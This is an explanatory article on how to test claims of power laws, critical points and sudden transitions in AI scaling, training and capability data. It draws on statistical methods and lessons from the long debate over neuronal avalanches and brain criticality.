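# Testing claims of power laws and sudden transitions in AI training and capability data against the criteria used for brain criticality

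## What is being claimed when AI data are said to show a power law or a threshold?

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Physicists find power laws near a critical point, where a system changes continuously from one kind of behaviour to another and fluctuates at all scales. Neuroscientists have argued for about twenty years over whether the brain operates at or near such a point, based largely on power laws in the sizes of its bursts of activity. Researchers now describe artificial intelligence in the same terms. Some report that activity in neural networks spreads in avalanches. Others report that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, that abilities appear abruptly once models reach a certain size, or that AI progress as a whole has changed pace.

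The debate over brain criticality is unresolved, but it still provides a useful standard for these claims. Yu (2022), in *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, found many controversial experimental results and no standard protocol for analysing them. Laboratories with different recording techniques define a burst of activity differently. But two decades of dispute have produced specific checks, such as comparison with rival distributions and with shuffled data, and each check has a known way to fail. An AI researcher can run those checks or show that a particular one does not suit the data, in which case it counts neither for nor against the claim.

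### Two things called a power law

In a power-law distribution, the probability of a size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where the exponent $\alpha$ is typically between 2 and 3. This usually holds only above some minimum size. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) introduces the idea by contrasting human height with town populations. An adult American man is about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme exceptions differ from that by only about a factor of two. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but this average is nearly useless because a significant share of the population lives in cities several orders of magnitude larger.

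With $\alpha = 2.5$, a sample of 10,000 events of size 1 or more should include about 316 that reach size 10 and about ten that reach size 100. It has about a one in four chance of containing an event of size 1,000 or more. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, these expected counts fall on a straight line.

A power-law curve describes how one measured quantity falls as another grows, $f(x) = ax^{-k}$. The usual example in AI is a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's loss (its average prediction error) to its size, the amount of training data or the computing used. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on such trends, 45 of which described them with a power law. If $k = 0.05$ and a small model has a loss of 4.0, ten times the computing lowers the loss to 3.57, a hundred times to 3.18 and a thousand times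 to 2.83. These points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The two plots look alike, but the statistics behind them have little in common. The town data are a list of sizes that nobody chose. The points on the plot are counts made from that list, and those at the far right depend on a few very large towns. Drawing a straight line through the counts is a poor way to test the proposed rule. It is better to calculate how probable the whole list would be under that rule.

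With a scaling law, the experimenter chooses the model sizes and measures the loss for each, so there is no natural frequency of different amounts of computing to measure. A scaling law should be judged by how far the measurements stray from the curve, whether a different curve would fit as well, and whether the curve predicts the loss of a larger model that hasn't been trained yet. In the example above, the loss drops by less than a third while computing grows a thousandfold, and many smooth curves look straight over such a small range.

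Many scaling laws are not pure power laws anyway. A common form, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the amount of training text. The constant $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Because of $E$ the plotted line must eventually bend and flatten. An analyst can straighten it by subtracting $E$, but has to estimate $E$ from the same data first.

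### Critical points, phase transitions and crossovers

When water in an open pan reaches 100 °C, its density drops abruptly as the liquid turns to steam. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies, and density is the order parameter, the quantity whose change marks the transition. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, calls a transition with such a jump first-order.

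At higher pressures, water boils at a higher temperature, and the difference in density between liquid and steam is smaller. At about 647 kelvin (374 °C) and 22 megapascals, about 220 times atmospheric pressure, the difference disappears. This is water's critical point, and the transition there is continuous. Near such a point, denser and thinner patches form across a wide range of sizes, including some large enough to scatter visible light, which turns the fluid cloudy. Physicists expect power-law distributions there because no patch size is typical.

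Beyond the critical point, water does not boil. Its density still falls as the temperature rises, quite fast in places, but always smoothly. This kind of change is called a crossover, and it stays smooth however much water the vessel holds. The best-known boundary that physicists draw in this region is the Widom line, which joins the points where a response such as the heat capacity or the compressibility is greatest. *Thermodynamic Crossovers in Supercritical Matter* (2026) describes such lines as ways to tell liquid-like from gas-like regimes where no genuine phase transition exists. A peak in a system's response is therefore weak evidence of a transition by itself.

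A claim of criticality is much narrower than a claim of a phase transition. A pan of boiling water goes through a phase transition but is nowhere near its critical point. Even if a language model gained some ability through a similar transition, that would be no reason to expect power-law distributions inside the model.

### Three things called sudden

People who say that AI improved suddenly may mean that a series jumped to a new level and then continued at its old rate, or that its slope changed without a jump. The two are hard to tell apart when data are sparse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted a capability index for Anthropic's models over time and argued against a jump alone. In November 2026, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and thought the points also fit a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times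 the earlier one.

OpenAI's record of its models' losses gives a cleaner example of a changed slope. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

For physicists, by contrast, a phase transition is a change that sharpens without limit as the system grows, so strictly speaking no finite system has one. Kadanoff illustrates this with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Below the critical temperature, reversing an external field also reverses the overall magnetisation. The magnetisation passes through zero gradually on a small grid and more steeply on larger ones, but it jumps only on an infinite grid. Kadanoff's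 reason is that the quantities that describe a finite grid come from a sum of finitely many exponentials, which is always smooth.

So the steepness of a single curve is very little evidence of a phase transition. The stronger test is how the steepness changes with the size of the system, and in a crossover it levels off. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and much later abruptly begins to get unseen examples right. Researchers often call grokking a phase transition because the curve from one training run is steep. Bi and colleagues argue that this claim can't be tested until someone specifies a measure of size that can grow while the rest of the set-up stays fixed. They train networks on addition that wraps around at a prime number, as hours wrap around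 at twelve, and use that prime as the size.

The break of February 2026 may be real and important, but "phase transition" could only be a metaphor for it, because a series of models plotted by release date has no size that grows towards a limit.

### What the data consist of

Claims of a power law or a threshold in AI rest on five kinds of data, ranging from about a dozen data points to millions.

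The largest data sets record events inside a network. An avalanche is a burst of activity that starts when activity rises above a threshold and ends when it falls back below it. Avalanches in the brain unfold over time, but in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) tracked them across a network's layers instead. They fed random inputs into untrained networks 3,000 layers deep and measured the strength of the signal at each layer, using the strength of the input as the threshold. An avalanche's duration is the number of layers for which the signal stays above the threshold, and its size is the signal's total excess over the threshold across those layers. The control parameter is the spread of the random connection weights. The signal grows with depth when the spread is above a critical value and dies away when it is below that value.

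Measurements during training are also plentiful, because software can log a network's state every few steps. But successive readings from one run depend heavily on one another, so the useful unit of data for the kind of test Bi and colleagues propose is the completed run.

Points on a scaling law are harder to obtain, because each usually requires a separately trained model, although some researchers also use checkpoints saved partway through training. Most of these laws concern pretraining loss, the average error of a base model in predicting unseen text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair coin toss at every token. The loss is the logarithm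 of a quantity called perplexity, so it is also known as log-perplexity. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

Claims about emergent abilities, which researchers report as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, are based on plots of benchmark scores against scale. The score may be the share of questions a model answers correctly or a less strict measure, and this choice can determine whether the curve has a step.

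Plots against release date have the fewest points and the least control, since data, methods and model size all change from one release to the next. Whether a speed-up appears can also depend on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but a single straight line fitted best on one of its four metrics, which was built from a set of coding tasks.

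| Kind of data | One data point | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Event sizes inside a network | One avalanche | About four million (Ghavasieh and colleagues) |
| Measurements during training | One logged reading, or one completed run | Up to 1,600 readings a run; 6,500 runs in the main sweep for addition (Bi and colleagues) |
| Loss against scale | One trained model or checkpoint | From 4 to several hundred per fit, mostly under 50 (Li and colleagues) |
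| Benchmark score against scale | One model's score on one test | 104 models in one purpose-built collection |
| Score or loss against release date | One model | 13 in OpenAI's loss series (Cotra and colleagues) |

More data make a statistical test stricter as well as more reliable. A trivial departure from a perfect power law is enough for a test to reject it when there are millions of avalanches, but when there are only thirteen models, quite different curves can all fit the data.

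### Why forecasters care

If a curve is smooth, a forecaster can measure small models and extrapolate to large ones. A threshold makes this unreliable, because measurements below it may not indicate what happens above it. The difference matters for safety rules that developers have begun to consider. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use loss as a shared measure. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to pass an agreed level of loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan accepts that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

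Setting such a limit just short of a dangerous ability requires a forecast of the loss at which that ability will appear, which is harder than forecasting the loss itself. Pachocki places GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The figure for mathematics describes results that had already appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

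A change in how fast loss falls changes the date at which any threshold is reached, but not the loss at which it occurs. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the pace that Cotra and colleagues measured before February 2026, and between five and six months at the later pace.

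## How is a power-law distribution tested properly?

The usual test for a power-law distribution is a procedure that Clauset and colleagues assembled from existing statistical methods. An analyst first estimates the exponent and the size above which the power law holds, then checks whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and finally compares the power law's fit with that of other distributions. The last two steps are needed because a power law can be fitted to any list of positive numbers, and data that pass the second step may fit another distribution just as well.

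### Why a straight line misleads

The older method, which dates back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, is to fit a straight line to the counts on logarithmic axes and read the exponent from its slope.

Clauset and colleagues tested line fitting on 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line through an ordinary histogram gave 1.39, with a stated error of 0.05. Using bins that widen with size, which are meant to help with the sparse tail, gave 1.19. A line through the cumulative plot, which shows the share of values at or above each size, came much closer at 2.4869, but its stated error was 0.0003, so the true exponent was more than forty standard errors away.

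The error that ordinary regression gives for the fitted slope is wrong because the method assumes that points scatter independently around the line in a bell curve. Logarithms of counts don't follow a bell curve, and neighbouring points on a cumulative plot aren't independent because they share nearly all their events.

A straight-looking plot is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve), and all three plots looked roughly straight. Analysts often quote $R^2$, the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, but it is usually high whatever the true distribution. In his informal summary of the work, *So You Think You Have a Power Law*, Shalizi (2007) says that $R^2$ has no "power" as a test, meaning that it rarely exposes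 a wrong distribution.

### Estimating the exponent

For sizes that can take any value above a minimum $x_{\min}$, the power law is

$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The factor in front makes the probabilities add up to one. If the events are independent, the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities of its members. The best estimate of $\alpha$ is the value that makes this product as large as possible, which is why statisticians call the method maximum likelihood. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the product:

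$$\mathcal{L} = n\ln\frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}} - \alpha\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the estimate, and the sharpness of the peak gives its standard error:

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}, \qquad \sigma \approx \frac{\hat\alpha-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On the artificial data above, this method gave 2.50 with an error of 0.02.

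If five events have sizes 12, 15, 20, 40 and 100, and $x_{\min} = 10$, the natural logarithms of their ratios to $x_{\min}$ are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which add up to 4.97. The exponent is therefore $1 + 5/4.97$, or about 2.01, and the error is $1.01/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. Without the event of size 100, the estimate would be 2.50, and the expected share of events that reach size 1,000 would fall from about one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

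Even the error of 0.45 is too optimistic, because the formula is an approximation for large samples. Clauset and colleagues also give exact results for the case where $x_{\min}$ is known in advance. If the true exponent is 2, they work out as follows:

| Events above $x_{\min}$ | Error from the simple formula | Average estimate | Actual spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.72 |
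| 50 | 0.141 | 2.02 | 0.147 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 2.002 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 2.0002 | 0.014 |

With a hundred times as many events, the error in the exponent is ten times smaller. The simple formula is good enough from about 50 events, which Clauset and colleagues suggest as a rough minimum for a reliable exponent.

### Where the power law begins

Maximum likelihood can't choose $x_{\min}$, because raising it removes data and so makes the remaining list look more probable. Clauset and colleagues instead try each observed value as a candidate. For each one they fit the exponent and calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

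$$D = \max_{x \ge x_{\min}} |S(x) - P(x)|$$

where $S(x)$ is the share of the retained events up to size $x$ and $P(x)$ is the share that the fitted power law predicts. They keep the candidate with the smallest $D$. If $x_{\min}$ is too low, the retained data include events that do not follow the power law. If it is too high, few events remain and chance makes the match worse.

In the five-event example, the fitted power law puts about 17% of events between 10 and 12, but the sample has none there. This is the largest gap between the two curves, so $D$ is 0.17.

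Sometimes two values of $x_{\min}$ fit the data almost equally well. *powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013) gives an example from records of how many people lost electricity in American blackouts. A minimum of 230,000 people gave an exponent of 2.27 and a distance of 0.06 between the data and the fit, while a minimum of 50,000 gave 1.78 and 0.1. The lower minimum keeps more data and has a smaller statistical error, so an analyst who set a limit on that error would report an exponent of 1.78 instead of 2.27.

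### Could a power law have produced the data?

Real samples never match a distribution exactly, so the analyst uses a goodness-of-fit test to check whether $D$ is larger than chance would explain. This involves generating many artificial data sets of the same size as the real one. Their values above $x_{\min}$ come from the fitted power law, and those below it are drawn at random from the real data. The analyst then fits each artificial set from scratch, including its own $x_{\min}$, and measures its distance $D$ from its own fit. The $p$-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger $D$ than the real data.

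The artificial data must be refitted because the exponent and range used for the real data were chosen to suit those data best. Without refitting, the artificial data would show larger distances, which would make the real data seem to fit a power law better than they do.

Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if $p$ is 0.1 or less. They recommend about 2,500 artificial data sets for a $p$-value accurate to 0.01. A small $p$ counts against the power law here, whereas in many experiments it supports the researchers' hypothesis by rejecting a less interesting explanation. The 0.1 cut-off is a convention, and *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model* (2024) notes that the network scientist Albert-László Barabási uses a more lenient one, accepting a power law when $p$ is above 0.01.

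Small samples can easily pass the test even when they don't come from a power law. In Clauset and colleagues' simulations, lognormal and exponential samples of up to about 100 values had average $p$-values above 0.1. The five events above would also pass, because five values drawn from a power law usually give a distance greater than 0.17.

### Would another distribution do as well?

The likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the data under two fitted distributions. Its statistic is

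$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \ln\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_2(x_i)}$$

which is positive if the data are more probable under the first distribution. The sign alone may be an accident. A method by the economist Quang Vuong therefore estimates how much $\mathcal{R}$ would fluctuate by chance, from the spread of the individual terms. A small $p$-value in this test means that the sign is trustworthy, and a large one means that the data can't separate the two distributions.

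Above 10, the best-fitting power law makes the five events only 1.1 times as probable as the best-fitting exponential does, and Vuong's formula gives $p = 0.93$. The exponential is the minimum alternative to rule out. A heavy-tailed distribution by definition falls off more slowly than any exponential, so the five events do not establish a heavy tail, let alone a power law.

The lognormal is much harder to rule out. It arises when many independent positive factors multiply together, as plausibly happens in many fields. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola, but a wide parabola looks straight over a limited range. If the natural logarithms of the sizes have a standard deviation of 5, the slope changes by only 0.18 across a hundredfold range of sizes.

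Analysts also test a power law with an exponential cut-off, $x^{-\alpha}e^{-\lambda x}$, which bends downwards at sizes around $1/\lambda$. The pure power law is the special case $\lambda = 0$, so the version with a cut-off always fits at least as well, and the test has to correct for this. A cut-off isn't necessarily evidence against the mechanism behind a power law, because, as Alstott and colleagues point out, a recording from a small patch of brain can't contain an event larger than the patch.

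The Python package powerlaw runs the fits and comparisons in a few lines of code. Two of the three people who wrote it worked in a group on critical brain dynamics at the US National Institute of Mental Health. *Fitting heavy tailed distributions* (Gillespie, 2014) describes a similar package for the statistical language R. The Python package leaves out the goodness-of-fit test, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes, so an analyst who uses only its comparisons has not tested whether a power law fits the data well.

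These comparisons are often inconclusive, including in work on AI. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) applied them to power-law fits in two language models, GPT2-Large and Pythia-1B. The power law beat the exponential in 14 of 145 fits for GPT2-Large and 5 of 64 for Pythia-1B, and the rest were inconclusive. All 209 comparisons with the lognormal were inconclusive. Reporting only the exponents would not have shown that most of the comparisons were inconclusive.

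### What happened to the 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. After comparison with other distributions, only one remained a strong case for a power law.

| Support for a pure power law | Data sets | Passed goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | 1 of 1 |
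| Moderate: other distributions remain plausible | Bird sightings, blackouts, book sales, city populations, religions, wars, citations, papers per mathematician, protein interactions, terrorist attacks | 10 of 10 |
| A cut-off improves the fit | Forest fires, solar flares, earthquakes, surnames, web hits, web links, internet structure, telephone calls, email address books, mammal species per genus | 6 of 10 |
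| None | Web file sizes, personal wealth, a bacterium's metabolic network | 0 of 3 |

For solar flares, the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a $p$-value of 1.00, the highest possible, yet a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better. For web file sizes and wealth, the power law did at least as well as every rival, but the test rejected it, so none of the distributions fitted well.

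Even for word frequencies, the case for a power law looks weaker than Clauset and colleagues claimed. They wrote that no alternative carried any weight, but their own comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive ($p = 0.69$). Alstott and colleagues also found that the two distributions fitted these data equally well. The lognormal could not be ruled out for any data set except web file sizes.

Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* objects to an article in *Science* that cited this analysis as showing that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws failed statistical testing. The objection is fair if failing means being rejected by the goodness-of-fit test, since only seven of the 24 were. If a power law must also fit better than the alternative distributions, almost all of them failed, though mostly because the data were inconclusive.

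### What the procedure assumes

The formulas multiply probabilities, which requires the events to be independent. They are also valid only if all the events come from one fixed distribution. If conditions change during a recording, the pooled data can resemble a power law even though no single period followed one. For example, a mixture of exponential distributions whose rates follow a gamma distribution approaches a power law at large sizes.

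The test also requires a sample of sizes, so it doesn't apply to curves of loss against compute. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) similarly rules out curves of price against time, because dates are not random draws.

Whole-number data require a different formula for estimating the exponent. Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to artificial whole-number data with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum, $x_{\min}$, of 1, and got an estimate of 4.46. If $x_{\min}$ is about 6 or more, substituting $x_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}$ for $x_{\min}$ in the continuous formula reduces the error to about 1%.

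The relevant sample size is the number of events in the tail, not in the whole data set. Fifty tail events may be enough to estimate the exponent if $x_{\min}$ is known. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 to locate $x_{\min}$ in simulations where they had deliberately made it hard to find. Some weight matrices in neural networks provide far fewer than fifty. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* includes a layer whose exponent was estimated from ten eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs.

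The sizes also have to cover a wide range. A common rule of thumb is that the plot should be roughly straight across at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. This helps decide whether a claim is worth testing, but it has no special statistical justification. The number of events needed to meet it depends on the exponent. One event in ten is at least 100 times the minimum size if $\alpha = 1.5$, but only one in a thousand is if $\alpha = 2.5$.

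A power law can pass a goodness-of-fit test over a range so narrow that the result is very little evidence that the data lack a typical scale. In *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, Virkar and Clauset (2012) fitted a power law to the 56 fastest of 879 tropical storms and hurricanes, those with winds above 122.5 knots. The fit passed the test with $p = 0.36$. Its exponent was 14.2, so only about one in 9,400 of these storms would reach twice the minimum speed.

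### When only binned counts survive

Many data sets come as counts in ranges, with the original sizes lost. Virkar and Clauset adapted the procedure to them. Under a power law, the probability that an event above $b_{\min}$ falls between $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ is

$$\frac{b_i^{1-\alpha} - b_{i+1}^{1-\alpha}}{b_{\min}^{1-\alpha}}$$

With an exponent $\alpha$ of 2 and bins that start at 1, 10, 100 and so on, the expected shares of the data are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and so on. The analyst chooses the $\alpha$ that makes the observed counts most probable. The remaining steps are the same as before, except that $b_{\min}$ must be a bin edge and the artificial data go into the same bins.

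Binning discards information, and the loss depends on the exponent. According to Virkar and Clauset's formula, estimating an exponent of 2 equally well takes about 1.5 times as many events with bins in powers of ten as with bins in powers of two. For exponents above 3, it can take nearly eight times as many, because most events fall into one or two of the powers-of-ten bins.

Alternative distributions also become harder to rule out. In simulations with binned data, Virkar and Clauset needed around 20,000 events before the test reliably favoured a true power law over a lognormal. When the data were lognormal, about 200 events were enough to reject the power law. The difference arises because a very wide lognormal can closely resemble a power law, but changing a power law's exponent can't give it a lognormal's curve.

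For the Californian earthquakes in the original 24 data sets, the goodness-of-fit test on the raw measurements firmly rejected a power law, and the comparison favoured a cut-off. After Virkar and Clauset grouped the same earthquakes into powers of ten, the power law passed with $p = 0.18$ and the comparison with a cut-off was inconclusive, only because the grouping had removed detail. They found strong support for a power law in none of the 12 data sets they studied.

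### Where critics disagree

Alstott and colleagues argue that the goodness-of-fit test is poorly suited to large data sets, because with enough data the noise in any real measurements will lead it to reject a power law. With 100 events, the observed and predicted shares can differ by roughly 10 percentage points before the test rejects the power law. With a million events, they can differ by only about 0.1 points, which may be too small to matter. They recommend comparing distributions to find which one describes the data best.

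This is a good reason not to treat rejection as conclusive when there are millions of events. But the comparison can favor one distribution even when all of them fit badly, as with web file sizes and wealth, and with enough data it also becomes sensitive to trivial differences. It is better to run both tests and report $D$, which measures how far the data depart from the power law, alongside the $p$-value. Large samples don't always lead to rejection. The telephone data had about 100,000 customers in the tail, and the power law passed with $p = 0.63$.

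Correlated data are a more serious problem, because they can make the test reject a power law that is exactly true. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated sequences of 100,000 values that followed a power law in the long run, but with each value depending on the one before. Values had to be about 407 steps apart to be independent, so each sequence carried only about as much information as 245 independent draws. The sequences therefore strayed from the power law about twenty times as far as 100,000 independent values would, and the test rejected the power law almost every time.

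They correct this by shuffling the sequence and keeping only a random subset no larger than the number of effectively independent draws. Shuffling alone would not help, because the test's result does not depend on order. With subsets of up to 245 values, the rejection rate fell to the intended 5%.

Gerlach and Altmann then returned to four real data sets for which the standard test had rejected a power law. They no longer rejected it for three of them, although they called the result for word frequencies uncertain. They still rejected it for the fourth, the number of connections per node in the internet. One of the three was a catalogue of 59,555 earthquakes, which they used to test the standard law of earthquake magnitudes (an exponential in magnitude, and so a power law in energy). They estimated that magnitudes stayed correlated across 791 events, which leaves only about 75 independent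 events.

A test on 75 events can reject very little, so the earthquake law passed mostly for lack of evidence. Varying the subset size gave a more useful result. Rejections became common at about 1,000 events, so the data count against the law only if correlations die out within about a hundred earthquakes, or roughly 20 days. Seismologists can debate whether correlations die out that quickly.

*Non-parametric power-law surrogates* (2022) avoids discarding so much data. It replaces the usual independent artificial data with sequences that follow a power law and preserve correlations from the original data. The test then compares the real data with power-law data that fluctuate as much as they do, which reduces false rejections.

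Others object to $x_{\min}$ because it lets an analyst ignore most of the data. Only about 0.2% of the 51 million telephone customers were in the tail, and the uncertainty in the size of that tail was twice the estimate. Virkar and Clauset reply that the claim usually concerns only the tail, and that including smaller events would bias the exponent. This is reasonable as long as the claim is limited to the tail, since a fit to 0.2% of customers doesn't show that telephone calls in general follow a power law. Choosing $x_{\min}$ automatically can also introduce errors, as *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reports for networks.

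Researchers also disagree about what should count as a power law. *Mind the Gap* (2026) contrasts the "pure" form that Clauset and colleagues test with a wider definition, $p(x) = \ell(x)x^{-\alpha}$, in which $\ell(x)$ may vary slowly as long as it levels off in relative terms at very large sizes. A distribution whose data fail the strict test could still satisfy the wider definition at sizes nobody has observed. Virkar and Clauset accept that their method would miss such cases, but answer that if $\ell(x)$ shapes the whole observed range, the sample gives no support for the mechanisms that make power laws interesting.

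All sides agree that failing to reject a power law does not confirm it. If the tests can't distinguish a power law from a lognormal, Alstott and colleagues recommend an experiment on the mechanism that generates the data. Shalizi suggests first asking whether the difference matters. An engineer planning for rare overloads may need to know only that the tail is heavy. The exact form matters much more when a theory predicts it, as theories of critical points do. But Shalizi warns that a theory will be hard to check if its only testable prediction is the shape of a tail.

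## Why did a good power-law fit not settle whether the brain is critical?

The debate began in 2003, when John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded spontaneous activity in slices of rat cortex with a grid of 60 electrodes. Each electrode picked up the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of the neurons around it. Beggs and Plenz counted an event whenever this signal dipped far enough below its average, and sorted the events into time bins a few milliseconds wide. They defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of bins with at least one event in each. As Carvalho and colleagues recount in *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* (2021), the probability of an avalanche of size $S$ fell as $S^{-3/2}$, and the probability of one lasting a time $T$ seemed to fall as $T^{-2}$.

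These exponents matched those of a branching process at its critical point. In a branching process, each active unit activates a random number of others in the next time step, and the average number is called the branching ratio, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a burst that starts with one unit activates $1/(1-\sigma)$ units on average before it dies out. If $\sigma$ is above 1, some bursts never end. At the critical point, where $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the exponents are 3/2 for burst size and 2 for burst duration. Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching ratio from their recordings and found it close to 1.

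The evidence for the power law itself was a straight line on logarithmic axes.

### Apparent power laws in awake cats

An awake brain is much busier than a brain slice in a dish and often has no visible pauses, so it was unclear whether it had avalanches. A 2009 study of awake monkeys reported that it did. Touboul and Destexhe (2010), in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?*, ran the same kind of analysis on recordings from eight pairs of electrodes in the cortex of awake cats. On logarithmic axes, the avalanche sizes looked like a power law when the threshold for detecting events was high, and more like an exponential when it was low.

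They then applied the fitting procedure of Clauset and colleagues, with two definitions of an avalanche's size:

| Size of an avalanche | Threshold | Power-law exponent | Share of data the fit covers | $p$ for the power law | Compared with an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed height of its peaks | Low | 5.32 | 4% | 0.94 | Exponential better |
| Summed height of its peaks | High | 2.01 | 88% | 0 | Exponential better |
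| Number of peaks | Low | 1.26 | 18% | 0.83 | Undecided |
| Number of peaks | High | 1.74 | 100% | 0.97 | Undecided |

The cat data ruled out a power law when size was defined as summed heights, but not when it was defined as the number of peaks, which is closer to what Beggs and Plenz had counted. With summed heights, the power law's exponent depended heavily on the threshold, and the fit passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test only when it covered 4% of the data. The exponential also fit poorly, with a $p$-value of 0.07 at both thresholds, which Clauset and colleagues would count as a rejection. With the number of peaks, the power law passed at both thresholds, and the comparison with the exponential was undecided.

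The controls were a bigger problem for the power-law evidence. Touboul and Destexhe found similar apparent power laws in upward peaks of the local field potential, which, unlike dips, don't tend to accompany the firing of nearby neurons. They also made surrogate data by giving the real dips random times, which removes any pattern in how activity spreads, and the plots still showed straight lines. Because the plots look the same with or without spreading activity, they can't be evidence about how activity spreads.

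Too little data does not explain the cat results. Touboul and Destexhe ran the same tests on a simulated network that tunes itself to a critical point, using 2,000 avalanches, about as many as they had from the cats. The power law passed with $p = 0.80$, and the test firmly rejected the exponential.

In *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings in Cat, Monkey, and Human Cerebral Cortex during Wakefulness and Sleep* (2012), Dehghani and colleagues extended the work to cats, monkeys and people with epilepsy. They recorded local field potentials and the firing of up to 160 individual neurons. Avalanches of firing never clearly followed a power law. Avalanches defined from downward peaks in the field potentials appeared to follow one, but so did those defined from upward peaks, and stricter tests did not confirm it.

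### A reply with more electrodes

Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, answered the statistical criticism with 16 recordings: seven from cultured slices, seven from anaesthetised rats and two from awake monkeys. They used 27 to 91 electrodes and collected at least about 12,000 avalanches per experiment. Because successive avalanches are correlated, they ran their likelihood-ratio tests on subsets of avalanches spaced several apart.

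All three estimation methods gave an exponent close to 1.5. The power law fit better than the exponential in all 16 recordings. A power law with a cut-off was also more probable than a lognormal in all 16, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In one of the monkeys, the power law fit better than the exponential at every detection threshold tested, from 1.5 to 5 standard deviations.

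Klaus and colleagues relied on the distance between the data and the fitted curve, which was smaller for the power laws than for the exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions. They chose not to rely on the $p$-value from the goodness-of-fit test because it is too strict with large samples, a reason Alstott and colleagues later repeated.

This reply doesn't really contradict the cat study. Klaus and colleagues defined size as a number of events, and the cat data were inconclusive under that definition. They also used several times as many electrodes as the cat study. Their results make an exponential distribution very unlikely for these recordings, but they are weaker evidence of a critical point because the sizes range only from 1 to at most 91, less than two orders of magnitude.

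### Does the cutoff grow with the system?

In any finite system a power law has to stop somewhere. At a critical point, the size at which it stops, $s_c$, depends on the number of units $N$:

$$s_c \propto N^{D}$$

The exponent $D$ depends on the kind of transition. If $D$ is 1.5, a network with four times as many neurons should have a cutoff eight times as large. The claim fails if the cutoff stops increasing as the system grows, because the avalanches then have a typical size that doesn't depend on the size of the system.

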